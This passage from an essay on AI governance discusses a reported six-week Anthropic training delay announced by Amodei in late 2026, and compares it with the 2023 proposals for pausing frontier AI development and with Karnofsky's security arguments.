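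On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

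This is a real change in what he was willing to do, but he didn't adopt the policy he had dismissed, a moratorium binding every developer. Anthropic delayed one of its own training runs, continued smaller-scale research, and set a date for starting again. The six-week delay was less than a quarter of the pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for in March 2023. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

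Of the 2023 proposals, it most resembles a surgical pause by a single leading lab. Amodei could have come to favour such a pause without becoming more pessimistic about alignment. Anthropic's next model would be far more capable than anything the company had in 2023, so training it before the company was ready would be more dangerous, even if his estimate of the risk had stayed at 10–25 percent.

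Karnofsky had given similar reasons in 2023. He said then that the world wasn't ready in information security or alignment science, and warned that improving security would take time. He feared that if someone stole a model's weights, other people could later make the model more dangerous, and nobody could take it back. He already saw this as a reason to stop training models slightly larger than GPT-4.
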